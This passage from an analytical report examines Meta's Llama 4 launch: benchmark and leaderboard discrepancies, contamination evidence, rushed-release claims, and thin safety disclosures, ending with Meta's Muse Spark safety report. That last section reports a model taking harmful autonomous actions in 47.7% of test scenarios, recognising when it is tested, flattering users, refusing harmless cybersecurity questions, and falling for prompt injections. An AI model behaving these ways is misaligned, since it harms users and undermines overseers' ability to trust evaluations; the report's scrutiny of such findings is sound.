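The coding results were the most damaging. Neowin described Maverick as supposedly matching DeepSeek's V3 in coding and reasoning, but VentureBeat put it well below V3 on Aider's tasks. Maverick's Aider score was similar to that of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an older model less than a tenth of its size. Maverick did better on BigCodeBench. It performed about as well as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the benchmark's harder subset, according to BigCodeBench results relayed by AI News.

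Coding tests measure different skills, so a strong result on one and a weak result on another is not in itself a sign of cheating. A model can be good at solving short, self-contained problems and poor at the kind of work programmers do every day. One developer whom Mowshowitz quoted thought Maverick was good for agents (programs that carry out tasks by calling other software) and that people were judging it on the wrong things. Mowshowitz replied that Meta had not presented it as a specialist.

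Maverick's LiveBench result is mildly reassuring. LiveBench's makers keep replacing the questions, so a model gains little from having seen old ones. If leaked answers had accounted for most of Maverick's scores, it should have fallen far behind its usual rivals there, but it finished next to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Meta was also selective about which competitors it showed. FastML noticed that Meta's launch chart of performance against price left out Gemini 2.5, which would have sat about 20 points above Llama. This selectivity does not make any published score false, but a reader of Meta's tables would have expected a better all-round model than outside tests showed.

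### The ten-million-token window

Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, and this is the claim that independent testing damaged most.

In an ordinary language model, attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. vLLM's developers explain that Llama 4 avoids most of this work because three out of every four attention layers compare tokens only within fixed, non-overlapping chunks of the text. Every fourth layer covers the entire input and has no built-in marking of each token's position. The idea is that a model that never learned to rely on particular positions should cope better with positions it has not encountered.

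Scout needed that ability because Meta trained it on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised length. The machine-learning author Andriy Burkov therefore called the 10-million-token window "virtual" and predicted low-quality output past 256,000 tokens. Meta's evidence that Scout could extrapolate to longer inputs came largely from tests in which the model had to find a planted fact in a long text or predict the next token in a very long stretch of code. A model can do both without understanding how distant parts of a document relate to each other.

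Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests that understanding with questions that require a model to follow events in order and to separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. At 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% correctly and Maverick 28.1%. The Decoder noted that Maverick was no improvement on the older Llama 3.3.

Burkov's objection can't account for this, since 120,000 tokens is less than half the length at which Meta trained Scout. The layers that attend to only one chunk at a time may be partly responsible, but nobody has demonstrated that. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the tests took place within days of the launch and because Gemini 2.5 Pro did better at 120,000 tokens than at 16,000, which suggests that the scores are noisy. However, the noise would have to be very large to account for a gap of 60 points.

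Meta's own model card contains a less obvious sign of the same weakness. In one test, the model reads a book about Kalamang, a language with few speakers, and then translates between Kalamang and English. A higher score means the translation matches a reference more closely.

| Model and direction | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick, into Kalamang | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Maverick, into English | 46.4 | 46.7 |
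| Scout, into Kalamang | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Scout, into English | 36.6 | 36.3 |

Giving the models the whole book instead of half brought no real gain in either direction, and both did slightly worse when translating into Kalamang. Meta presented these figures as a strength because its earlier models could not take in so much text at all, but the second half of the book seems not to have helped the new ones.

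Few customers could have tried the full 10-million-token window anyway. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that the initial limits on Scout were 131,000 tokens at Cloudflare and 3.5 million on Amazon's Bedrock service. vLLM's developers could fit 1 million tokens on a server with eight H100 chips, and recommended several servers for 10 million. The advertised figure described how much text the design would accept and was a poor guide to how much the model could use.

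### Evidence of contamination

Searching Llama 4's training data would be the direct way to check whether it contained test questions. Meta has named only broad sources, including public web data, licensed data and public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* marks some details of the data as not disclosed. Outsiders therefore have to infer from the models' behavior what they were trained on.

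Some accidental contamination is likely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites Meta's own Llama 2 paper as finding significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Llama 4 trained on far more text than Llama 2, and Mowshowitz argued that a company using more than 22 trillion tokens has to work hard *not* to train on benchmarks. He also mentioned that a model can come to fit particular tests without any leaked questions, if a team repeatedly adjusts it and keeps the changes that raise its scores.

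The LiveCodeBench problems in Meta's model card date from October 2024 to February 2025, after the August 2024 cutoff Meta gives for its main training data, so that data can't have included them by accident. Maverick scored 43.4 on them, against 27.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of the previous generation. A good part of the improvement in coding must therefore have some other source. The dates are weaker evidence against the anonymous post, which concerned post-training, because that stage comes after the main run and many of the problems were public by early 2025.

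If someone had mixed test sets into post-training, the gain from the base model to the finished assistant might look abnormal. On MMLU-Pro, Maverick rose from 62.9 to 80.5, a gain of 17.6 points, and Scout gained 16.1. Llama 3.1 405B gained only 11.8, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 15.1 between its 3.1 base version and its 3.3 assistant, so Maverick's gain looks large but not abnormal. The comparison is rough, because Meta showed the base models five worked examples before each question and the assistants none, and because a better method of reinforcement learning would also widen the gap. The comparison doesn't support the accusation, but it would only have caught a fairly crude version of the practice.

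Researchers also look for contamination by changing the questions. Rewording should make little difference to a model that has learned the subject, but a model that has memorised the original questions may do worse. A drop in score does not by itself prove contamination, however. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded about 100 MMLU questions and found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.1% to 63.5%. *MATH-Perturb* altered 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics test, and on the harder alterations OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.49 points and a Google model lost 12.9. Some of that loss came from models applying a familiar method to problems where it no longer worked, which is a different weakness from having seen the answers. A drop of 10 or 15 points for Llama 4 would therefore be similar to the drops in other models and would not show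 what anyone intended.

Mowshowitz reproduced one comparison that he said "sure looks like cheating", but he added that careless handling of web data could have produced the same pattern.

Even a clean result on every available check would leave room for doubt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models and their safety, notes that no single detection method covers all types of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were trained on test questions with worked solutions. Their scores rose enormously, yet almost all the detection methods then did about as well as random guessing. Most of those methods rely on signs of memorised text, and the models seem to have learned the reasoning without memorising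 the wording.

Maverick is not a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over exactly. But the anonymous author described something close to mixing worked answers into post-training, and if a competent team did that, outsiders probably couldn't detect it. The lack of proof is therefore weaker evidence for Meta than it would be if the detectors were reliable. The post-training data would settle the question, and a named former employee with documents might too.

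## Whether rivals' releases rushed the launch

A common explanation for Llama 4's poor results is that Meta released it too soon. Cheap, capable models from China, especially those from the startup DeepSeek, had threatened Meta's position as the main supplier of open-weight models. According to this explanation, Meta responded by releasing Scout and Maverick before it had finished their post-training.

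Meta was certainly under pressure from rivals, but it is much harder to show that this made the company release models that a few more weeks or months of work would have fixed. Some evidence even suggests that DeepSeek delayed Llama 4.

### Meta's position before the launch

Zuckerberg told Patel that a year earlier Llama had been the only really innovative open-source model, and that now there were "a bunch of them". In January 2025 DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that the company said could match ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost.

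At the end of that month, when Meta reported its quarterly results, Zuckerberg said the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, but "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that Llama 4 mini had finished its main training run, and that Meta's reasoning models and larger model were "looking good too".

In its launch post, Meta claimed that Maverick was comparable to "the new DeepSeek v3" on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. DeepSeek had updated V3 on 24 March, so Meta was probably still revising its comparisons in the two weeks before launch. The post did not mention R1, the DeepSeek model that had caused the most alarm, and Meta had no reasoning model to compete with it.

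### The Saturday release

Meta released the models on Saturday 5 April, 24 days before LlamaCon, its scheduled conference for Llama developers. In Interconnects, Lambert called the choice of day "utterly bizarre" and pointed to a change in Meta's public code which suggested that the company had moved the release forward from Monday 7 April. The Verge reported that when someone on Threads, Meta's social network, asked why Llama 4 had come out at the weekend, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready."

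Al-Dahle gave the same reason on the Monday, in the statement that blamed uneven quality on the services hosting the models. VentureBeat summarised this as bugs caused by a "fast rollout". His statement is the closest thing to an on-the-record admission of haste, but it concerns the hosting services, and he was saying that the models themselves were finished.

Some early experience supports him. One prompt had made Scout repeat itself, but when Willison reran it through another service, Groq, the model followed his instructions, although its answer was short.

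If Lambert read the code correctly, Meta moved the release up by two days, to Saturday. Losing two days would matter little for post-training, but it could easily have left hosting companies unprepared. The Saturday release is therefore decent evidence that Meta hurried the rollout, but almost none that it cut the training short.

LlamaCon doesn't support the claim much either, since Meta still had more than three weeks before that deadline when it launched. Rivals' plans might explain why it didn't use the extra time. Patel later named OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as models that seemed to be beating Maverick, and both came out in mid-April. By launching on April 5, Meta could publish its comparisons before either was available. This is a plausible motive, but nobody at Meta has confirmed it.

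### Reports of delay and alarm

The reports of trouble inside Meta mostly rely on unnamed people. The weakest evidence is a January post on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously about their companies. TechIssuesToday's *DeepSeek allegedly has Meta in panic mode* relays the post's claims that DeepSeek V3 had already beaten Llama 4 on benchmarks and that Meta's engineers were scrambling to copy DeepSeek's methods. Outsiders could not check the first claim, because Llama 4 would not be released for more than two months.

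The technology publication The Information had better sources for a similar story. Its report, as summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, cited two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next Llama. Meta had also set up four teams, or "war rooms", to study DeepSeek.

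A Meta spokesperson told The Information that the company regularly evaluated all competitive models and had done so since it formed its generative AI group. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector*, another spokesperson, Jon Carvill, played down the alarm. The statement about regular evaluation is not a denial that the teams existed, and Meta probably studied DeepSeek closely.

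But none of the four teams, as the report describes them, was assigned to speed up Llama 4's release. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models cheaper to train and run, one was to find out what data it had used, and one was to consider restructuring Llama to be more like DeepSeek's models. Applying these lessons would have taken time, so if Meta did so, DeepSeek's success could have pushed Llama 4 back from the "early 2025" date Zuckerberg had mentioned.

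The best anonymously sourced report came from The Information on Friday 4 April, the day before the launch. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice and might do so again. One reason was that the model had fallen short of Meta's hopes on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta was also worried that the model was worse than OpenAI's at humanlike voice conversation. *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal, 2025), Reuters' account of the launch, repeated these points.

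The Information published this report before anyone outside Meta could test the models, so its sources could not have been explaining a failure with hindsight. It deserves more weight than most for that reason, and the weak results on outside coding and puzzle tests broadly fit what the sources described. Android Central's *Meta's Llama 4 model is running behind schedule* adds that sources spoke of increased pressure after DeepSeek arrived.

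The report is less helpful on the launch date. The sources said Meta was aiming for "later this month", which The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul* restated as the end of the month. If Meta did plan to launch at the end of April, it changed the plan very suddenly. If the sources were speaking loosely, they could have meant a planned release on Monday 7 April. The anonymous poster who accused Meta of training on test questions also alleged an end-of-April deadline, but anyone could have guessed that from the date of LlamaCon.

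The delays suggest that Meta was not rushing throughout the winter, since a panicked company would presumably have released the model on the first planned date. They are less persuasive evidence about the last few weeks, because each postponement makes the next more embarrassing, and a company that has waited twice may not be willing to wait again. Lambert complained that Meta had taken "too long to ship", and that expectations had become impossible to meet as a result.

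According to The Decoder, Meta had also considered putting Llama 4 into its own Meta AI assistant first and publishing the weights later. That would have given its engineers time to find faults before outside developers did. Instead, Meta did both on the same day.

### What two former employees said

LeCun is the best-known insider to have blamed pressure from above. Heikkilä reports in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that he said Zuckerberg had pressed the generative AI group to develop and deploy faster, and that this caused communication to break down. LeCun said the group should have used researchers' new ideas but kept to what was "essentially safe and proved".

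This supports the claim that Meta was in a hurry, but not the claim that it stopped post-training early. LeCun complained that pressure made the group choose unadventurous methods, which a few more weeks of work on the same model would not have changed. The interview also dates the pressure only to "last year", so it isn't clear how much of it came before the launch. Futurism misreported the account, writing that Zuckerberg had pressured LeCun's own unit. In Heikkilä's article, Zuckerberg pressured the generative AI group, and LeCun worked in fundamental research.

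LeCun's description of the methods as safe is also debatable. Llama 4 used a design that was new to Meta, although DeepSeek had by then shown that it worked. LeCun also regards large language models as a dead end, so he might call the methods behind almost any Llama model safe.

Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR until Meta laid him off in October 2025, described a different problem in an interview summarised in The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025). He said a shortage of computing resources had caused conflict inside Meta as language models became the industry's main concern. Such a shortage would be more likely to delay a model than rush it, unless the team released the model as it was because it could not get more computing resources.

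Tian also objected when someone online blamed the laid-off teams for Llama 4's weak performance. Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* reports that he replied with a row of question marks and said Meta had discarded him after he did the dirty work. He had just lost his job and had an obvious interest in avoiding blame. His reply suggests that Meta had used researchers from outside the main team to deal with problems, but he did not say which problems or whether a deadline had caused them.

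### Other explanations for the weak models

Haste is only one possible cause, and the others make somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished post-training | Later versions of the same base models do much better | Meta released no such versions |
| Inexperience with mixture-of-experts | Problems in all three models, and bugs in the software that runs them | Behemoth also disappointed, and hosts had bugs |
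| Long-context attention | Results get worse as inputs get longer, with little effect on short tasks | Poor results on long stories, but also on coding tasks |
| Poor training data | Weak base models and little benefit from greater size | Behemoth reportedly improved little on earlier Llamas |
| Divided management | Disputes over resources and an inconsistent launch | Former staff described conflict, and the advertised score belonged to another version |
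| Trouble with Behemoth | Maverick learns less from its teacher, and Behemoth takes up staff and chips | Meta said that Behemoth had improved Maverick substantially |

Several of these could be true together, and DeepSeek may be behind two of them. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting, Meta had debated for more than a year whether to adopt a mixture-of-experts design, and DeepSeek's success with one was a turning point. If the decision came late, Meta may have rushed Llama 4's design and not just the finishing. More post-training could hardly have fixed a rushed design, because the design is set before the main training run begins.

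With enough chips, Meta could have made a late change, starting both the Scout and Maverick training runs after R1 appeared in January and still leaving time for post-training. On 32,000 chips, the number Meta used for Behemoth, Scout's 5.0 million chip-hours of training would take about six and a half days and Maverick's 2.38 million about three. But Meta may not have had that many chips free, since Behemoth was still training and Tian described a shortage.

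Zuckerberg's remark about Llama 4 mini is some evidence against such a late restart, since that model had finished its main training run by the end of January. But Meta never released a model by that name. It may have been an earlier name for Scout, the small model that Zuckerberg later called Little Llama, or a model Meta abandoned.

The attention design could account for the models' trouble with long documents, which a few more weeks of polishing probably would not have fixed. But it does not explain why Maverick did badly on ordinary programming tasks, where the inputs are much shorter.

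Data quality is hard to assess from outside. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI systems, concluded from Meta's heavy pruning of its post-training data that "data quality matters a lot". The pruning shows that Meta found a problem in that data and acted on it, but outsiders can infer little from it about the quality of the trillions of tokens in the main training run.

Maverick's finished assistant scored much higher on MMLU-Pro than its base version, which counts against the idea that post-training was badly incomplete. If Meta had abandoned post-training halfway, the gain would more likely have been unusually small. But multiple-choice questions don't measure everything, and Meta could have finished the training that helps with them and neglected programming.

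The private tests on LMArena are also evidence against a rushed launch. Meta had variants on the site from at least mid-February, so its engineers had weeks to try different kinds of post-training. They may have spent too much of that time on conversation and too little on code, but that would be a problem of priorities rather than a lack of time.

### Whether more time would have helped

If Meta had simply run out of time, it should have been able to fix the models after launch, because post-training is much cheaper than the main training run. Zuckerberg described the Llama 4 release to Patel as "the first version". He reminded Patel that Llama 3 had improved through versions 3.1 and 3.2 in the year after its launch, and said Meta had "a roadmap like that for this year too".

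The hosting services fixed their bugs, but Meta released no improved Scout or Maverick, so the weights available for download in April 2025 remained the best public version of each model. Little Llama, which Zuckerberg expected "over the next few months", did not appear either.

This is evidence, though not decisive, that haste was not the only cause. Meta reorganized its AI work that summer, and the new leaders may have lost interest in a model line with a damaged reputation. If so, Meta never seriously tried to fix the models, and nobody can say how well that would have worked.

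Behemoth is a better test because Meta did give it more time. According to Quartz, citing a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Meta first planned to present the model at LlamaCon, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to make it better than earlier Llama models, and staff disagreed about whether it was good enough to release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, adds that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so these were delays to internal plans.

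Meta did not release Behemoth in the autumn. Lockwood, citing the New York Times, writes that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. A less reliable report, Mashdigi's *Meta is secretly developing a new AI model codenamed Avocado*, says that senior executives discussed dropping Llama 4 altogether. The Kaitchup's *2026 Predictions*, which looks back on the year, confirms only that Behemoth was still unreleased at the time of writing.

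Even after months of extra work, Meta was not willing to publish Behemoth, despite the test results it had advertised in April. This is the strongest evidence that Llama 4 had problems that time alone would not solve, but it doesn't fully apply to Maverick. Behemoth had about five times as many total parameters, and Zuckerberg said Meta had to build new infrastructure just to post-train it. Maverick might have improved more with the same extra time.

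The promised reasoning model would have been the most direct response to R1. In January Zuckerberg said that Meta's reasoning models were looking good, but by the end of April he said only that one would come out "at some point". He said consumers did not want to wait half a minute for an answer, so speed and cost mattered more to Meta's products. That is a sensible reason to give a reasoning model lower priority, but it does not fit well with the goal of leading the field.

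Meta never released a reasoning model under the Llama 4 name. On 8 April 2026, a year after the Llama 4 launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented a "natively multimodal reasoning model" as the first of a new family.

### Pressure to release and pressure to impress

SiliconANGLE (2025) compared Behemoth's delay to similar trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic, which also faced rivals. OpenAI released a model it had intended to be GPT-5 under the more modest name GPT-4.5, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.5 Opus. Meta likewise withheld Behemoth, which suggests that competition still left it a choice.

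Meta's later timing supports this. Pressure from Chinese models did not ease after April 2025, but Meta let the gap grow for a year and a half before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported the 816-billion-parameter model on 15 October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American release, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

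Lambert asked in April 2025 whether Meta had panicked and felt that this was its "one shot at being state of the art". Artificial Ignorance's *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* quotes the question and describes the troubled launch as a natural consequence of growing pressure on the leading developers. That is a plausible account of Meta's mood, but as an explanation of the 1417 score it confuses two kinds of pressure.

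Time pressure could account for faulty hosting, thin documentation and perhaps some weakness in the models. It might also explain why Meta had no Arena score to publish for the released Maverick. The experimental version's name includes the date 26 March, ten days before the launch, and LMArena later needed about six days to rank the released version. Meta therefore had time to get the released version ranked by public vote if it was ready by late March, but not if it was finished only in the last few days before launch.

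But a shortage of time cannot explain why Meta published the score of a version it had not released, since leaving the number out would have taken no time. The pressure to look competitive is more relevant to that decision. Zuckerberg had said that Llama 4 would lead, and second place on LMArena supported that promise, while the released model's 32nd place would not have.

A later launch would not have removed the temptation to advertise a flattering score. Meta might have wanted one even more at LlamaCon than it did on 5 April, because o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were out by then. It could also have released the same models on the same Saturday and described them accurately. Developers would still have been disappointed by Maverick's coding ability, but they would have had no reason to accuse Meta of advertising a model they could not download.

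## What was tested for safety and what was reported

There is no reliable evidence that Meta hurried Llama 4's safety testing, though it might have if it hurried the launch. Meta published so little about the tests that outsiders can't tell how long they took or, for the most part, what they found.

Intelligibberish's unsigned article *Meta Pushed Llama 4 Out the Door Over Safety Team Objections* (2026) alleges that Meta's safety staff recommended a delay and that leaders went ahead anyway. It credits the website Futurism with uncovering internal documents, but Futurism does not appear to have published any such report. Because the allegation has no traceable source, it deserves no weight.

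Court testimony from February 2026 is better evidence, but it concerns Meta's chatbot features. Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, reported that Damon McCoy, a computer science expert, told the court that Meta had released them without proper testing, according to internal documents. This doesn't establish anything about Llama 4, because a company can test a model carefully and still neglect the product it builds on that model.

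Meta gave no dates for any of its safety tests, so there is only weak evidence of how long it tested the final weights of the released Maverick. The experimental version's name includes the date 26 March. If Meta finished the released version after that date, it had at most ten days to test the final weights before release. It could have done most of the testing on earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) and repeated only the key tests at the end.

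### What Meta said it did

In its launch post, Meta described precautions at each stage of development. It filtered the data for the main training run and included safety examples in post-training. Testers then attacked the models with hostile prompts, both by hand and automatically, and Meta used the results for further post-training.

For the automated attacks, Meta used a method it called Generative Offensive Agent Testing, or GOAT. The software simulates a moderately skilled attacker in a conversation of several turns, which can expose weaknesses that a single prompt would miss. Meta said GOAT covered known kinds of risk and left its human testers free to look for new ones. Meta did not say how many conversations it ran or how often the attacks worked.

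Meta also offered developers separate filter models. Llama Guard checks users' requests and the model's answers against a developer's rules. Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

The only figures in this part of the launch post are about politics. Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that it showed a strong political lean half as often. Meta had good reason to reduce needless refusals, but a model that refuses less in general may also refuse less when it should. Meta published no figure for how often Llama 4 complied with harmful requests, which readers would need to judge whether this happened.

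### Tests for severe risks

Meta's model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), gives the fullest account of the safety testing and also covers Maverick. Meta singled out three areas of "critical risk".

| Risk | What Meta said it examined | Testers | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out an attack | Not named; experts designed some of the tests | None |
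| Child safety | Whether the finished model could produce harmful output, with tests extended to multiple images and languages | An unnamed "team of experts" | None |
| Cyberattack | Whether Llama 4 could automate attacks or find and exploit security flaws | Not named | No plausible risk of a catastrophic outcome |

The model card includes no scores, pass marks or durations for any of these safety tests. It reports Maverick's results on ordinary benchmarks, including chart reading, to a tenth of a point, but not how often the model refused requests for help with a weapon.

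Meta's finding on cyberattacks rules out catastrophes but leaves open how much the models might help an ordinary criminal. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described its tests but gave no conclusion. Outsiders cannot count this as a good result, but it is not a sign of a bad one either, since Meta presumably would not have released models it had found dangerous. The heading of that passage also lists radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but the text beneath it mentions tests only for chemical and biological weapons.

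Meta does not seem to have added results later. ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' documents, saved the passage on severe risks in July 2026, and the wording matches the original card.

### Meta's own framework

Two months before the launch, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to write such rules. The framework assigns a model to one of three levels according to its uplift, meaning how much it would help an attacker carry out certain scenarios.

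| Level | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario | Do not release |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

The scenarios cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In one, a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network cheaply or quickly, without human help. Meta set no numerical thresholds, explaining that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to support them. Experts would judge the uplift, and senior managers would approve the assessment.

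The lack of numerical thresholds in the Llama 4 card is therefore consistent with the framework, but Meta could have stated which risk level it assigned to the models. If Meta applied the framework, it must have judged Llama 4 to be moderate risk, because the framework permits release only at that level.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework may not have applied to Llama 4. It covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and neither the launch post nor the model card states whether Llama 4 qualified. In its marketing, Meta called Behemoth one of the world's smartest language models, but mostly compared the two models it was releasing, Scout and Maverick, with mid-range rivals such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Outside tests later found Scout and Maverick less capable than the most advanced models. Meta could therefore reasonably have left them out of the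 framework, but if it did, the model card should have included that.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the rules themselves, objecting that the meaning of "uniquely enable" was unclear. If a rival's model already made an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely, however dangerous it was. The ambiguity matters more for stopping development than for release, because Meta would withhold any model that reached the high level, which requires only significant uplift. The Center also complained that the framework covered only misuse by people, not the risks of models acting on their own.

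### The missing technical paper

In the framework, Meta said it planned to keep sharing information about its evaluations through "artefacts like model cards and research papers". Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no research paper.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's long paper on the previous generation, described experiments on uplift. In one, 62 volunteers from inside Meta attempted a hacking exercise, first without the model and then with it. In another, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant uplift in either. The paper gave enough detail for readers to question the number of volunteers or the choice of tasks. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned only "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations", which may or may not have included such experiments.

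Meta does not appear to have published an equivalent paper since. *The Llama 4 Herd*, the independent compilation from January 2026, cites no technical report from Meta.

The framework set out a plan but did not promise a paper for every model, so Meta broke no firm commitment by not publishing one. Outsiders still received less information than they had a year earlier.

Ratings of Meta's openness cannot fill this gap, because they measure disclosure rather than safety. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave Meta a point in December 2025 for explaining how it acquires training data, citing the broad list of sources in the Llama 4 model card. A company that published alarming test results could still score well on disclosure, while one with a harmless model could score badly.

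### Which version Meta tested

A safety result, like an Arena score, applies only to the model version tested. More post-training, a filter or a different system prompt can change what a model refuses.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first of the models that succeeded Llama, later showed how much results can differ between a bare model and the Meta AI assistant built on it. The bare model wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the assistant refused 30.3% in its default mode and 17.6% in its slower Thinking mode. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the bare model's rate was 62.9% and the assistant's was 50.1% in Thinking mode.

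It is often unclear which version of Llama 4 Meta's statements describe. In the launch post, Meta gives its figures on political topics for "Llama 4" without saying whether that means Scout, Maverick or both. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested systems that combined a Llama model with Llama Guard 3, a filter from the previous generation. People who download Maverick do not get that protection unless they install a filter themselves.

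Meta recommended that developers use safety filters, and it has since published a newer one, Llama Guard 4. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it screens both text and images for categories such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. Filters help a business keep customers from abusing its chatbot, but they don't stop someone who runs the model privately to get harmful answers, because that person can leave them off.

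Meta also released a compressed version of Maverick, which needs less memory, and base versions of the models, which have not had the safety training that the card describes for the assistants. It ran its reported tests on the uncompressed models. Compression probably makes little difference to refusals, but Meta published no comparison. The base versions' lack of safety training is likely to matter much more.

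Meta has published nothing about safety checks on the versions it showed to LMArena's visitors, which included the experimental Maverick and 27 private variants counted by outside researchers, so nobody outside the company knows whether it ran any. The danger was smaller than in a full release, since visitors could not download these versions and Meta could withdraw one at any time. Under the framework, the planned type of release affects which tests Meta runs, so a lighter check would have been reasonable.

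Meta reported no measurements of sycophancy for any version of Llama 4, although it would have been an obvious thing to test in the experimental Maverick, which often complimented people on their questions.

Meta was more open about the early versions of Muse Spark. It said it had given them to a small percentage of users before the main release, after preliminary risk assessments and with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse switched on. Meta could have published a similar note on the LMArena variants in a few lines.

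### Open weights and the case that Llama 4 added little risk

Meta cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta may terminate the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the files, but Meta relies on the user to do so. A flaw that Meta missed before the launch could remain in circulation indefinitely. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A company releasing open weights therefore has more reason to test thoroughly beforehand and to publish what it found.

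Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open source encourages competition and innovation by giving people free access to powerful and often expensive technology. It adds that outsiders can test an open model independently. They did so with Maverick, though they can test a model this way only after its weights are released.

The better defence is that models below the frontier add little risk. An attacker gains only what Llama 4 can do beyond the tools already available, and in April 2025 those included DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model that had outscored Maverick. By this reasoning, releasing Llama 4 probably made little difference to anyone planning a serious attack.

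This argument is fairly persuasive for weapons and sophisticated hacking, but an average over general tests is a poor guide to a particular skill. A model could be mediocre at programming but know a lot of biology. Meta wrote that it had run its cyber challenges on "peer models" as well as on Llama 4, so publishing that comparison would have given outsiders direct evidence for the argument about hacking.

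The argument is much weaker for child safety and other everyday harms. Producing abusive material takes little ability, so the risk depends on how readily a model complies with requests for it. A weaker model may comply as readily as a stronger one, or more readily.

### Safety reports for the Muse models

Meta reported far more about its next family of models. On 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, it announced a successor to its 2025 framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework adds the risk of loss of control, in which models act autonomously in ways people might struggle to stop. This addresses part of the Center for AI Policy's complaint. Meta also promised to publish reports with its test results, the reasons for its release decisions and the limitations it was still working on.

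The Muse Spark report, dated 28 April, is more than 150 pages long. Meta concluded that the model was probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because the tests could not rule out that it would substantially help an attacker. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and went ahead with the release.

| | Llama 4 model card | Muse Spark report |
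|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Not given | Given before and after safeguards |
| Scores on severe-risk tests | None | Dozens, most of them beside rivals' scores |
| Versions tested | Often unclear | Bare model, a version without safety training, and the Meta AI assistant |
| Who judged the risk level | Not given | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Figures on general content safety | Political topics only, in the launch post | None |

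Some of the results are unflattering. In one test of prompt injection, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In another, which gives a model autonomy and a motive to misbehave, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took none. Apollo Research, an outside group, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model the group had previously examined. A model might behave better when it suspects a test. In its own follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

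A second outside firm, the security company Irregular, published its own account in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It reported that Muse Spark had solid basic knowledge of hacking. According to Meta's report, the model scored zero on Irregular's harder test, which requires a long chain of steps.

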